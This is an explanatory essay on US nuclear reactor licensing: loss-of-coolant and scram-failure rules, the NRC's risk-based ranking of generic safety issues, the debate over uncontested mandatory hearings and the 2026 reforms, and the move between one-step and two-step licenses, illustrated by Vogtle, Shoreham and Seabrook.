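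The AEC tried to keep these results inside the agency and at first did not tell the Joint Committee. The Washington Post reported the Idaho tests on May 26, 1971. On June 19 the AEC announced interim limits, before its own technical group had finished studying the problem. The limits required the cladding to stay below 2,300°F in a loss-of-coolant accident, and companies had to assume that the emergency water would miss the core while the original water was still rushing out. To meet the limits, some plants might have to cut peak power, by an estimated 7% or 8% at Turkey Point in Florida and 2% at Indian Point 2.

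The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, attacked the limits as too weak, and some Oak Ridge researchers privately shared its doubts. In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant an operating license. Opponents could now raise the same question at every plant.

The AEC responded with a single national hearing on the limits, which began in January 1972 and lasted until the summer of 1973. Opponents cross-examined the AEC's own experts, and some of them testified to their doubts. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.46, followed in December 1973. After a loss-of-coolant accident:

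- the cladding must not get hotter than 2,200°F;
- oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core must keep a shape that water can cool;
- cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

The oxidation limit addressed the Oak Ridge finding that time mattered as well as temperature. Companies also had to use pessimistic assumptions in their calculations, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate.

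The rule settled what a company had to prove, but experiments continued for years. LOFT did not run its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core until December 1978.

### What if a reactor did not shut down?

Designers of emergency cooling systems assume that the chain reaction has stopped. Normally, after a fault such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, automatic equipment drops the control rods into the core, a rapid shutdown called a scram. If the rods stay out, the reactor keeps producing far more heat than radioactive decay alone would, and the rising pressure could break the cooling system. Engineers call this an anticipated transient without scram, because the first fault is of a kind they expect during a plant's life.

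In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, argued that the AEC was too confident in reactor shutdown equipment. Plants had several identical sets so that one could fail without harm. But a shared fault, such as a design error or bad maintenance, could disable every set at once, and adding more identical sets would do little to prevent this.

The manufacturers thought such a failure was too unlikely to justify expensive changes. Experience could not easily show whether they were right. To be 95% confident that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, one would need to see about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Reactors shut down far too rarely to provide that many attempts, so both sides had to argue from estimates.

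The AEC's staff published a position on the problem in September 1973, and the ACRS then counted the issue as resolved. In *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1976), the committee explained that the issue was resolved only "in an administrative sense." The technical evaluation and the changes to the plants were unfinished, and the argument continued for another eight years.

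On February 25, 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down. Either of two circuit breakers should have cut the power holding up the control rods, but neither opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators discovered that the same breakers had also failed three days earlier, but the operators had shut the reactor down by hand and not noticed the failure. The reactor was at low power both times and was not damaged. The failure was very close to what Epler had described, with two similar parts failing together after poor maintenance.

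In June 1984 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62. It required plants to add equipment that worked differently from the existing shutdown system, so that one fault would be less likely to disable both. The requirements varied by reactor type. Boiling-water reactors, for example, needed a second way to insert the control rods and a way to pump in enough boron to stop the reaction. The rule came fifteen years after Epler's warning, and dozens of reactors had received operating licenses in the meantime.

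### The lists of generic issues

The ACRS published its first list of generic issues on December 18, 1972. By April 1976 the lists contained 41 resolved items and 31 pending ones. In the previous thirteen months, the committee had resolved four items and added eight, including fire protection and sabotage.

"Resolved" usually meant that the agency had issued a rule or guidance, or that an industry code covered the subject. The NRC's staff considered nine of the 31 pending items resolved, but the committee disagreed on the grounds that they lacked adequate documentation or its approval.

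In October 1976 the commissioners told the staff to plan how to finish this work. Congress required such a plan by law in December 1977. The NRC had to identify "unresolved safety issues," take any necessary action, and report its progress every year. It used the term for questions that affected several plants, cast doubt on whether existing requirements were adequate, and involved conditions that would probably be unacceptable over a plant's lifetime.

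The staff then had to decide which problems to work on first. According to the NRC's *Appendix G*, a history of the program, the staff tried simple categories in 1977 and a points system in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island that year raised many new issues, and the staff decided the points were too subjective. In December 1983 the commissioners approved a method based on risk and cost.

### How the NRC ranked an issue

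The method compared the cost of a fix with the radiation dose it would prevent:

R = C ÷ (N × F × T × D)

Here C is the total cost to the NRC and the industry, N is the number of reactors affected, F is the yearly reduction in the chance of an accident at each reactor, T is the average number of years the reactors have left, and D is the dose to the public from one accident. The NRC measured D in person-rem, the sum of the doses everyone receives. R is therefore the cost in dollars of preventing one person-rem.

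Suppose 20 reactors share a faulty valve design, and each has 25 years left on its license. Better valves would reduce the chance of a core melt by four in a million per reactor each year. For the dose, take 2.7 million person-rem, one of the NRC's standard figures for a severe accident. Ignore any savings from avoiding damage to the plants. The calculation is then:

1. The reactors have 20 × 25 = 500 years of operation left between them.
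2. The valves would prevent an expected 500 × 0.000004 = 0.002 accidents.
3. This would avoid 0.002 × 2.7 million = 5,400 person-rem.
4. The valves cost $400,000 per plant, and the NRC spends another $400,000 on staff time, for a total of $8.4 million.
5. R is $8.4 million ÷ 5,400, or about $1,560 per person-rem.

From September 1995, the NRC gave an issue with a potential risk reduction of this size medium priority if the cost was below $2,000 per person-rem, and low priority if it was above. The valves would therefore rank as medium priority, and the NRC would plan to work on them without delaying more urgent problems.

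If each plant must shut down for two days to install them, replacement electricity adds $12 million to the cost, at the NRC's estimate of $300,000 a day, and raises R to about $3,780. The issue then falls to low priority, and the NRC would normally stop working on it.

A fix that cut the yearly chance of core damage at a reactor by more than one in 10,000 ranked high regardless of what it cost. Before mid-1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set that threshold at one in 100,000, and the faulty valves would have ranked at least medium whatever the fix cost. The agency raised its thresholds because it thought it was spending effort on issues that led to no improvement in safety.

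The staff knew that many of the inputs were rough. When the risk was very uncertain, they usually chose a higher estimate to avoid neglecting a real problem, and managers could change a ranking that seemed wrong. The NRC used the ranking only to decide whether an issue deserved more work. It did a fuller analysis before requiring a change, and if a plant needed the change to be adequately safe, the owner had to make it regardless of cost.

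The NRC processed about 836 issues between 1983 and 1999. It could close an issue by fixing the problem, dropping the issue, merging it with another, or deciding that existing requirements were good enough, so 836 is not the number of problems fixed. The NRC has since replaced the ranking method, but the program continues, and the list has grown to include issues from the Fukushima accident. The agency's own judgment, given in *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, is that its staff resolved the issues with significant potential risk "in a timely manner."

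### Should licensing have waited?

When the ACRS discussed pressure vessels with the commissioners in the 1960s, its members saw no need for a moratorium and wanted the AEC to keep judging each plant separately. A serious accident seemed very unlikely, and the AEC could order a plant to run at lower power if its emergency cooling looked inadequate.

Treating a problem as generic also helped plants that were not under review. Some of the oldest reactors had almost no emergency cooling, and the 1971 limits required their owners to analyze and improve it by July 1974. Owners of plants under construction had already agreed to install stronger systems. Walker concludes that the questions about emergency cooling could be answered with enough time, money and effort, and eventually were.

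The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1971 that the AEC should have established that reactors were safe before it let companies build so many. Licensing reactors also weakened the AEC's case for safety research. In the late 1960s the federal budget office asked why safety research should cost more every year if the AEC had already judged the plants safe enough to license. The AEC replied that many safety questions remained and that a construction permit did not allow a plant to run. It did not get the increase it wanted, and spending on water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

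Waiting could also make a problem harder to fix, because altering a finished plant may mean shutting it down. The cost of such backfits later became a major complaint against the NRC. The ranking formula gave a fix lower priority if it cost more. It also gave lower priority to fixes for older reactors, which had fewer years left in which a fix could prevent an accident. An issue could therefore lose priority just because the NRC had delayed dealing with it.

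## Are compulsory hearings worth holding when nobody objects?

Compulsory hearings that nobody has requested are probably not worth holding for most reactors if the purpose is to catch mistakes by the NRC's staff. In recent decades these hearings have added months to licensing and have never led the agency to refuse a license. But they have added conditions to a few licenses and made the commissioners explain their decisions in public. In June 2026 the NRC moved the hearing to the start of the review, before the staff has reached any conclusions to check. A law signed that December appears to end the requirement.

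### What the NRC decides at an uncontested hearing

In a contested hearing, an opponent raises specific objections, for example that a company has underestimated how high a river could flood. Each side presents evidence, and a licensing board decides who is right. A mandatory hearing, also called an uncontested hearing, covers the questions nobody has raised. Even a plant with determined opponents needed one, because opponents rarely challenge more than a few parts of an application.

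Congress created the hearing requirement in 1957 and in 1962 limited it to construction permits. The NRC later applied it to early site permits and combined licenses too, because it regards an early site permit as a partial construction permit and a combined license as containing a construction permit.

The law did not specify what the hearing should decide. For years the NRC used it as a "sufficiency review," a check on whether its staff had done their job. In a 2005 decision on an early site permit for Clinton, Illinois, the Commission explained that a licensing board should ask whether the staff's review was adequate and whether logic and facts reasonably supported the findings, without redoing the analysis. The NRC recalled in its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (Federal Register, 2026) that the staff had "prime responsibility for technical fact-finding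 on uncontested matters."

Suppose the staff has accepted a company's estimate of the strongest earthquake likely at a site. The board would ask which records the staff had checked, why they trusted the company's method, and whether their conclusion followed. It would not make its own estimate, and it could approve the review even if its members would have preferred a more cautious figure.

Environmental questions required more of the presiding officer, meaning the board or the commissioners running the hearing. Until 2026, besides judging the staff's environmental review, the presiding officer had to weigh the plant's costs, benefits and alternatives independently and decide whether the NRC should issue the permit.

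### The Vogtle hearing

The hearing on Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia was the first for a combined license. Southern Nuclear, the company that would run the two reactors, applied in 2008, and the staff finished its safety evaluation in August 2011. The commissioners held the hearing themselves. They sent written questions to the staff and the company in advance, questioned panels of witnesses over two days in late September, and then sent more written questions.

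On February 9, 2012, about six months after the safety evaluation, the Commission ruled by four votes to one that the staff's review was adequate. The hearing does not explain the whole wait, because the Commission did not finish approving the reactor's standard design until December 2011.

The Commission added a condition to the licenses requiring the company to inspect and test the plant's squib valves, which the emergency cooling system depends on. A small explosive charge opens each valve. Firing uses up the charge, so operators can't test the valve by opening and closing it like an ordinary one. In March the Commission put the same condition on the licenses for two reactors of the same design at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina. It also required that plant's owner to prepare for an extreme natural event that cuts off power.

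Chairman Gregory Jaczko voted against the Vogtle licenses. The Fukushima accident had happened eleven months earlier, and he wanted a binding commitment that the company would make the resulting safety changes before the reactors ran. The majority thought the NRC could require those changes later, as it would for other plants. The NRC began issuing orders requiring such changes a month after the vote, and they covered Vogtle too.

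### The move to written hearings

The NRC still used much the same format in 2023, when it considered a construction permit for the Hermes test reactor in Tennessee. In *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings*, written for the think tank Third Way, Norman and Burns (2024) estimate that the hearing delayed the permit by four months and cost about $500,000 in staff time. Burns is a former NRC chairman.

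In February 2024 Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chairman, asked the agency's lawyers how to make the hearings more efficient. They proposed five options in April. Norman and Burns give the time each would take from the end of the staff's review to a decision:

| Form of hearing | Who presides | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written submissions only | Commission | 2 months |
| Public meeting with oral presentations | Commission | Up to 3 months |
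| Public meeting with presentations and a panel to answer questions | Commission | 3 months |
| Public hearing before a licensing board | Licensing board | 3 months |
| Public meeting of NRC experts who did not do the review | Senior NRC official | As little as 2 months |

The slowest options would take only about a month longer than the fastest, so the format mattered less than the timing. Any hearing held after the staff had finished would delay the license.

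The lawyers recommended written hearings for new types of reactor and the last option for repeat designs. After the Norman and Burns article appeared, the commissioners adopted a hearing based entirely on written submissions from the company and the staff. This did not remove the delay. At Kemmerer, about three months passed between the staff's safety evaluation and the Commission's decision.

### The case for ending the hearings

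In 2007 an NRC task force recommended that the Commission ask Congress to repeal the requirement. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports its main figures, along with later ones. The institute favors nuclear power and wants to end the hearings, but most of its numbers come from the NRC:

- Each of three hearings on early site permits took about 2,000 to 3,000 hours of staff time. At the NRC's 2024 rate of $321 an hour, that is $642,000 to $963,000.
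- The NRC expected a hearing on a future combined license to take 6,000 to 6,750 hours, or about $2 million.
- For Hermes, the NRC estimated 1,500 hours for the hearing and 18,000 for the whole application review, so the hearing took about 8% as much work as the review.

The NRC charges companies for this time, and the institute thinks it reasonable to assume that a company spends about the same amount on its own preparation.

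Delay may be more expensive than staff time. Norman and Burns cite an Idaho National Laboratory study that found companies could get their licenses four to seven months earlier without the hearing. Jeremy Harrell, head of the advocacy group ClearPath Action, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the average delay was six months. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Energy subcommittee discusses nuclear reform bills, draft legislation* (2026), he also said the hearings took roughly 1,500 hours of staff preparation and cost applicants millions of dollars. At $321 an hour, 1,500 hours comes to less than half a million dollars, so most of those millions would have to come from the companies' own preparation and from the delay. But a company can sometimes start work while it waits for a permit, as TerraPower did with its early site work at Kemmerer.

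Supporters of repeal also argue that the hearings did nothing for safety. In July 2023 a member of Congress asked Dan Dorman, then the NRC's top staff official, whether an uncontested hearing was necessary for a plant to operate safely. "I don't believe it is," he replied. The Breakthrough Institute reports that none of these hearings had led to findings different from the staff's. By the time a hearing took place, the ACRS had also reviewed the application.

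Secrecy is less of a problem than it was in 1957. The public can read license applications and safety evaluations online, and federal law now gives people a right to request government records. Representative Troy Balderson said at a July 2026 committee session that reactor licensing already offered more than 20 opportunities for public input, according to *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing*, from the Office of Rep. Scott Peters.

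### The case for keeping them

A long run of approvals does not prove that the hearings were useless. The staff's reviews may have been sound every time, or the test may have been too easy to pass, since a review only had to be adequate. Staff who expect commissioners to question them may also check their work more carefully, which would not show up in the results. Nobody has measured this effect, so it is hard to say whether it was worth several months.

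The conditions that the commissioners added to the Vogtle and Summer licenses are the clearest sign that a hearing could improve a license. Both plants had already been through a full staff review and an ACRS review by then. But the Commission was going to grant the licenses anyway, and the NRC could have imposed the same requirements by order.

The hearings also made the commissioners take responsibility for a decision. Anyone could read why four of them thought Vogtle should get its licenses and why Jaczko did not. If the commissioners had left the decision to the staff, the disagreement might have stayed inside the agency.

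The old hearings gave ordinary people little voice. The NRC acknowledges that the public could read the documents but could not take part. Harold Green, a law professor and former AEC lawyer, made a broader complaint in 1974, calling public participation in reactor licensing a "great delusion." He argued that citizens had little influence at hearings because the company and the AEC's staff had usually settled their differences by then. Opponents could cross-examine witnesses only if the hearing was contested. Green's criticism is a good reason not to treat an uncontested hearing as public participation, but the hearing could still be useful as a check on the staff.

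### What the NRC changed in 2026

The NRC changed both its regulations and its policy. Its rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), published on April 15 and effective May 15, removed the requirement that the presiding officer make environmental findings.

Those findings dated from a 1971 case, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. A federal appeals court held that the AEC could not leave environmental issues out of mandatory hearings that covered safety. The AEC responded in 1972 by listing the environmental findings required at its hearings. In 2007 the NRC removed the safety findings from its hearing rules but kept the environmental ones.

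In 2026 the NRC argued that the court had required only equal treatment of safety and environmental findings. Since the rules no longer listed any safety findings for the hearing, the NRC reasoned, they did not have to list environmental ones either. This follows from the NRC's reading of the case, but the agency achieved equal treatment by dropping both sets of findings from the hearing rules. The NRC must still make the findings that the law and its other regulations require before it issues a permit, though it doesn't have to make them at a hearing.

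The rule also deleted wording that placed the hearing before the decision on an early site permit or combined license. The NRC expected the changes to shorten reviews but did not estimate the savings, saying it lacked reliable data.

The second change was the policy statement, which took effect on June 8. Under the policy:

- The hearing takes place about 30 days after the NRC accepts a complete application for review, as close to the proposed site as practicable.
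- The commissioners hand the job to the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, its top staff official, who can pass it to the head of an office. An NRC facilitator runs the hearing, and at least one senior executive attends.
- The staff explain the application and the review process, including any hazards and unusual features they know of. The company can speak for up to 30 minutes. All the presentations together should normally take no more than an hour.
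- Members of the public then have up to three hours for questions and comments, with a limit of five minutes at a time. They can send written comments for another two weeks.
- The staff publish a summary and answer any questions they could not answer on the day.

Nobody issues a decision at the end of the new hearings. The Commission expects the staff to take comments into account "as appropriate." The new policy also applies to applications that were already under review, according to the NRC's *NRC Modernizes Reactor Licensing Hearings, Moves Public Input Earlier in Process* (2026). The agency did not ask for public comment before adopting the policy, on the grounds that people could take part in each new hearing.

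### Can an early hearing check the staff's work?

No, because the staff have barely started, and the NRC doesn't claim otherwise. In its policy statement, the NRC called another formal check on the staff "simply unnecessary" because they already consult the commissioners and the ACRS on significant new designs and problems.

An early hearing can affect what the staff look at. Residents who know that a road floods every spring can help more by telling the reviewers before they study the site than after. The new format is also closer to the informal event the Joint Committee had in mind in 1957 than a sufficiency review is. But the NRC already held a public meeting near the site after it accepted an application, so the new hearing may not add much.

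Vogtle shows what an early hearing would miss. Under the 2026 policy, the hearing would probably have taken place in 2008. The staff would not have finished studying the squib valves, and the Fukushima accident was almost three years away. The commissioners could still have raised both subjects later, but they would not have been required to question the staff about them at a hearing.

The NRC justifies the change partly by pointing out that the AEC's conflict of interest ended with the AEC. That addresses one of the original concerns, but not the Joint Committee staff's 1961 worry that too few people with technical training were checking the regulator's engineers. In 2026 the NRC dropped the sufficiency review while also narrowing the work of the ACRS, the other main check on the staff.

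A reasonable compromise would have been to keep the sufficiency review for new reactor designs and drop it for repeats. The NRC's lawyers suggested something similar in 2024, but they also wanted the Commission to preside over the hearing for the first plant at any site. The Breakthrough Institute objected that this would cover the vast majority of projects. Limiting the review to new designs would have met that objection and focused the commissioners' time on the reactors the staff knew least about.

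### The bills to end the requirement

In the previous Congress, Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, proposed making the hearing optional. He reintroduced the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act in September 2025 with two Democrats, Kim Schrier and Marc Veasey, according to PC Patriot's *Griffith, Schrier, Veasey Introduce Nuclear Licensing Reform Bill* (2025). A Senate version had been pending since May.

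According to an unofficial summary on Congress.wiki, under the House bill the NRC would publish a notice and wait 30 days. If nobody asked for a hearing, it could issue the permit or license without one. If somebody did, it would have to use informal procedures for the hearing.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on November 11, 2026 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Lawmakers had already added it to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much larger bill on energy and infrastructure permits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, dated November 8, lists the House bill as Section 1501 of that act.

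The Senate passed the larger bill later that month, 62 to 33. Freedom Bunker's *Fast-Track For Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a repost of a financial blog, describes the Senate's version as ending the requirement to hold a hearing when nobody objects. The House then approved it, 249 to 176 (WHYY, *House passes bill to speed up energy, infrastructure permits*), and President Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). If these accounts of the bill are right, the NRC no longer has to hold even the early hearing it designed six months earlier.

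Repeal will now save less time than the four to seven months its supporters estimated. Their figures are for hearings held after the staff's review, and the NRC stopped holding those in June.

People who want a hearing can still ask for one, but they will have to raise specific objections and meet the NRC's new rules for contested cases. The rules apply to proceedings announced on or after December 3, 2026, the day Trump signed the law. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, they set strict deadlines for finishing hearings and no longer require staff to provide a hearing file. The NRC dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have made it harder for local groups to take part.

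## Why did the United States add a one-step license, and why have developers gone back to two?

The NRC created a one-step license in 1989 because the old procedure left its last major decision until a company had spent nearly all its money. Developers of new reactors have gone back to two steps because the one-step license requires a mostly finished design before construction, and they usually don't have one.

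### Two finished plants without a license

Delay costs far more at the second step than at the first. Suppose a company pays 10% a year for its capital. If a dispute holds up its construction permit for a year after it has spent $50 million on plans, the delay adds $5 million. If it has spent $4 billion on a finished plant, a year's delay adds $400 million, or more than $1 million a day.

In the 1960s the Long Island Lighting Company expected its Shoreham reactor to cost about $70 million. The company got a construction permit in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC began requiring workable emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant before granting a full-power license. In February 1983, with Shoreham nearly complete, Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in the planning. Governor Mario Cuomo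 supported the county.

The company wrote its own plan and kept going. The NRC let it test the reactor at up to 5% of full power from 1985 and granted a full-power license in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant for $1 to the state, which would dismantle it. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and never operated commercially.

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire ran into the same problem but eventually operated. Its owners got construction permits in 1976 and planned two reactors for about $1 billion. They abandoned the second in 1984 and finished the first in 1986. Part of the ten-mile zone was in Massachusetts, and in September 1986 Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit evacuation plans for that part. The main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, went bankrupt in January 1988. The NRC did not grant the full-power license until March 1990, by which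 time the single reactor had cost about $6.5 billion.

Meanwhile, in November 1987, the NRC had changed its rules so that it could approve an emergency plan written by the company if the state and local governments would not cooperate. It assumed that officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. This is a reasonable assumption, and without it a governor could have vetoed a decision that Congress had given to a federal agency. But the NRC made the change while two plants worth billions of dollars were waiting for it. Justice Douglas had predicted in 1961 that an agency would find it hard to refuse a finished reactor, and opponents of both plants thought this was now happening.

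### Changing requirements and unfinished designs

The emergency planning rule did not exist when either company chose its site. Many other requirements changed while plants were under construction. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led to new rules on separating electrical cables, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to many changes to equipment, control rooms and training.

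A backfit is a change that the regulator requires to a plant that it has already approved or that the company has already built. One backfit can cause several others. For example, stronger pipe supports may block a cable tray, and moving the tray may mean redoing its fire protection.

In 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter test for backfits, and it revised the test in 1988 after losing in court. Under 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC must normally show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip this analysis if the plant needs the change to be adequately safe or to comply with existing requirements. The rule therefore mainly discourages the NRC from requiring marginal improvements.

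Companies also caused much of their own rework. Engineers often drew parts of a plant only shortly before crews built them. When the drawings for two systems conflicted, workers might not find out until they had installed one.

### What made reactors so expensive?

*Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) reports that 75 reactors that companies began building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates, even without counting interest.

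Komanoff (1981), in *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, found that a unit of generating capacity cost 142% more, after inflation, at nuclear plants completed in 1978 than at those completed in 1971. He attributed most of the increase to stricter safety requirements. Komanoff was a critic of nuclear power, though, and did not think the requirements were pointless, because as the number of reactors grew, each one had to become safer to keep the total risk from rising.

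Others blamed the companies. A 1985 cover story in *Forbes* called the nuclear program "the largest managerial disaster in business history." The best evidence for this view is how much costs varied under the same regulator. Florida Power & Light finished its St. Lucie 2 reactor in 1983, about six years after getting its permit, for about $1.4 billion. The reactor was about the size of Shoreham and cost roughly a quarter as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because St. Lucie 2 was largely a copy of the reactor next to it and, unlike Shoreham, did not face a hostile county government.

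Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, broke costs down by component and activity and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that. Labor productivity at recent plants was as much as 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design also tended to cost more than the first, although one would expect builders to get better with practice.

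These studies conflict less than they seem, because the same lost hour of work can have both kinds of cause. A crew that has to wait for new drawings because the NRC changed a rule looks unproductive. Extra paperwork looks like regulation even when inspectors demanded it because a contractor welded badly. High interest rates also made every delay more expensive, and some companies slowed construction on purpose because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Regulation clearly accounted for a large part of the increase, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share, and it is even harder to say how much of that share was unnecessary.

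### The combined license

In April 1989 the NRC adopted 10 CFR Part 52, which lets a company settle most questions before it builds. It can get a site approved through an early site permit, and a reactor designer can get a standard design certified for use at many sites. A combined license then brings the approved site and design together and authorizes both construction and operation.

The NRC still has to confirm that the company builds the plant it described. Part 52 provides for this through inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each item pairs a check with the result it must produce. For example, the company might have to run an emergency pump and show that it delivers at least a stated amount of water per minute. The company performs the checks and reports each result to the NRC, whose inspectors examine a sample. The company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds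 that the plant meets all the criteria.

This replaces a broad question, whether the plant is safe enough to run, with hundreds of narrow ones that mostly have yes-or-no answers. The narrow questions are much harder to reopen. They also cover only what is on the list, so a plant could pass every test and still have a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group opposed to nuclear power, challenged the rule. In 1990 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the NRC had to offer a hearing after construction if significant new information came up. The full court reversed this in 1992 and upheld the whole rule. In October of that year Congress put the combined license into the Energy Policy Act. Opponents can still ask for a hearing shortly before fuel loading, but they must present evidence that the plant does not or will not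 meet a particular criterion and that this would make it unsafe. The Commission may let the plant run while the hearing continues.

### How it worked at Vogtle

The owners of Vogtle 3 and 4, the only two reactors running under a combined license, originally expected to spend about $14 billion and finish in 2016 and 2017.

| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined license | February 2012 | February 2012 |
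| NRC finds all criteria met | August 2022 | July 2023 |
| Commercial operation | July 2023 | April 2024 |
| Direct inspection hours | 34,400 | 19,100 |

At the end of construction, the new procedure worked as its designers had intended, and no governor or licensing board delayed either finished reactor. The company reported on July 29, 2022, that Unit 3 had met its last criteria, and the NRC cleared it to load fuel five days later.

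The trouble came earlier, during construction. A certified design has two main tiers. Tier 1 contains the most important features, which the company cannot change without the NRC's approval, and Tier 2 contains supporting detail that it can often change by itself. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC now thinks some applicants put more into Tier 1 than they needed to. Builders at Vogtle who wanted to move something might therefore need to amend the license first.

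Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Licensing*, pointed out the irony that the one-step license made it harder to change a design during construction. Under the two-step procedure, a company could reroute a pipe without asking the NRC, because the NRC had not yet approved the final design. Under the one-step license, the company had to request an amendment, pay the NRC $272 an hour to review it, and give opponents a chance to challenge it. Lochbaum counted more than half a dozen such requests from Vogtle in 2013, including one about how the company built the plant's foundation.

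By the end there were 195 requests for license amendments, or about 17 a year, along with 9 exemptions and 18 approved alternatives to engineering codes, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*. The list of tests for Unit 3 also shrank, from 875 when the NRC issued the license to 398 after later amendments, according to *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, the company's manager for the tests.

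The NRC now suggests that some of this paperwork revealed nothing important, but inspectors did find real problems. In 2021, a special inspection of electrical work at Unit 3 led to two preliminary findings against the company, both above the agency's lowest level of safety significance.

The two reactors cost nearly $35 billion, including $3.7 billion that Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, paid the owners when it left the project. Each was about seven years late. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed construction drawings when work began, factories delivered faulty modules, and few American workers had recent experience of building a reactor. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. That July, the owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two reactors of the same design after spending about $9 billion on them.

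So the combined license prevented the kind of dispute that stopped Shoreham, but it did not keep construction costs down or stop a half-built plant from becoming worthless. If late licensing decisions had been the main cause of high costs at the older plants, removing them should have helped Vogtle much more than it did. This evidence is limited, however, because the amendments were themselves a form of regulation and the builders were out of practice.

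More encouragingly, the NRC spent 44% fewer inspection hours on the second reactor than on the first, which suggests that the one-step license would work better for a company building its tenth copy of a design than for one building its first.

### Why new designs use two steps again

Most of the companies now applying are building their first reactor. A combined license would require them to finish most of the design, wait for approval, and then ask permission for important changes as they learned how to build the reactor. A construction permit avoids this by leaving most of the design open until the second step.

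Kairos Power chose this route for its Hermes test reactors, TerraPower for Kemmerer, and Long Mott Energy for four gas-cooled reactors beside a Dow chemical plant in Texas. Long Mott applied in March 2025, and chemXplore's *NRC Issues FONSI for Dow and X-energy Long Mott Nuclear Project* lists the permit's approval under November 9, 2026.

A two-step review also takes less work when the NRC has already reviewed a similar design. The NRC reviewed the construction permit for Hermes 2 in ten months, using 60% fewer resources than it had for the very similar first Hermes.

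The return to two-step licensing has brought back its old weakness. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025) quotes Edwin Lyman, the physicist who directs the group's work on nuclear safety. He argues that the NRC's staff met their schedule at Kemmerer partly by leaving hard questions for the operating license. The staff wrote that they "did not come to a final determination" on whether the plant's functional containment was adequate. If it proves inadequate, Lyman argues, TerraPower cannot practically add a conventional containment building to a plant already under construction.

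The regulations allow the staff to leave such questions open, and TerraPower is building at its own risk, though the federal government has agreed to pay up to $2 billion of the cost. But Lyman has identified a real problem. It makes sense to postpone a question about a valve, which the company can replace, but postponing one about the containment is much riskier. If the containment design proved weak, the NRC would have to either accept it or impose a multibillion-dollar loss.

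Containment has also been an issue at Long Mott, where a local group called Waterkeeper won a hearing on its objections. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026), the licensing board dismissed the group's claim that the design broke the rules on functional containment. The board admitted two of the group's four original objections.

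### Eighteen months for a decision

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 tries to shorten both kinds of licensing. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* requires the NRC to set these deadlines in its regulations:

- no more than 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor;
- no more than 12 months for a decision on whether an existing reactor may keep operating.

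The time limit runs from the first required step and can stop running only if the applicant fails to do its part. If the NRC runs late, the fees it can collect are limited. The order also requires the agency to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules due within 18 months, by November 23, 2026.

The order blames the NRC for the lack of new reactors, saying the agency guarded against remote risks without regard to the cost. This claim has some merit, since the NRC charges by the hour, which makes long reviews expensive. But of the 14 reactors with combined licenses, companies finished two and abandoned two during construction. The owners of the other ten already had their licenses, so slow regulation cannot explain why they did not build.

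A deadline gives reviewers a reason to set priorities, and the Kemmerer and Hermes 2 reviews show that the NRC can work faster than it used to. In a two-step procedure, though, the first deadline also gives reviewers a reason to leave difficult questions for the second review. The NRC is also losing staff. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks," according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions.

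### Rewriting the regulations

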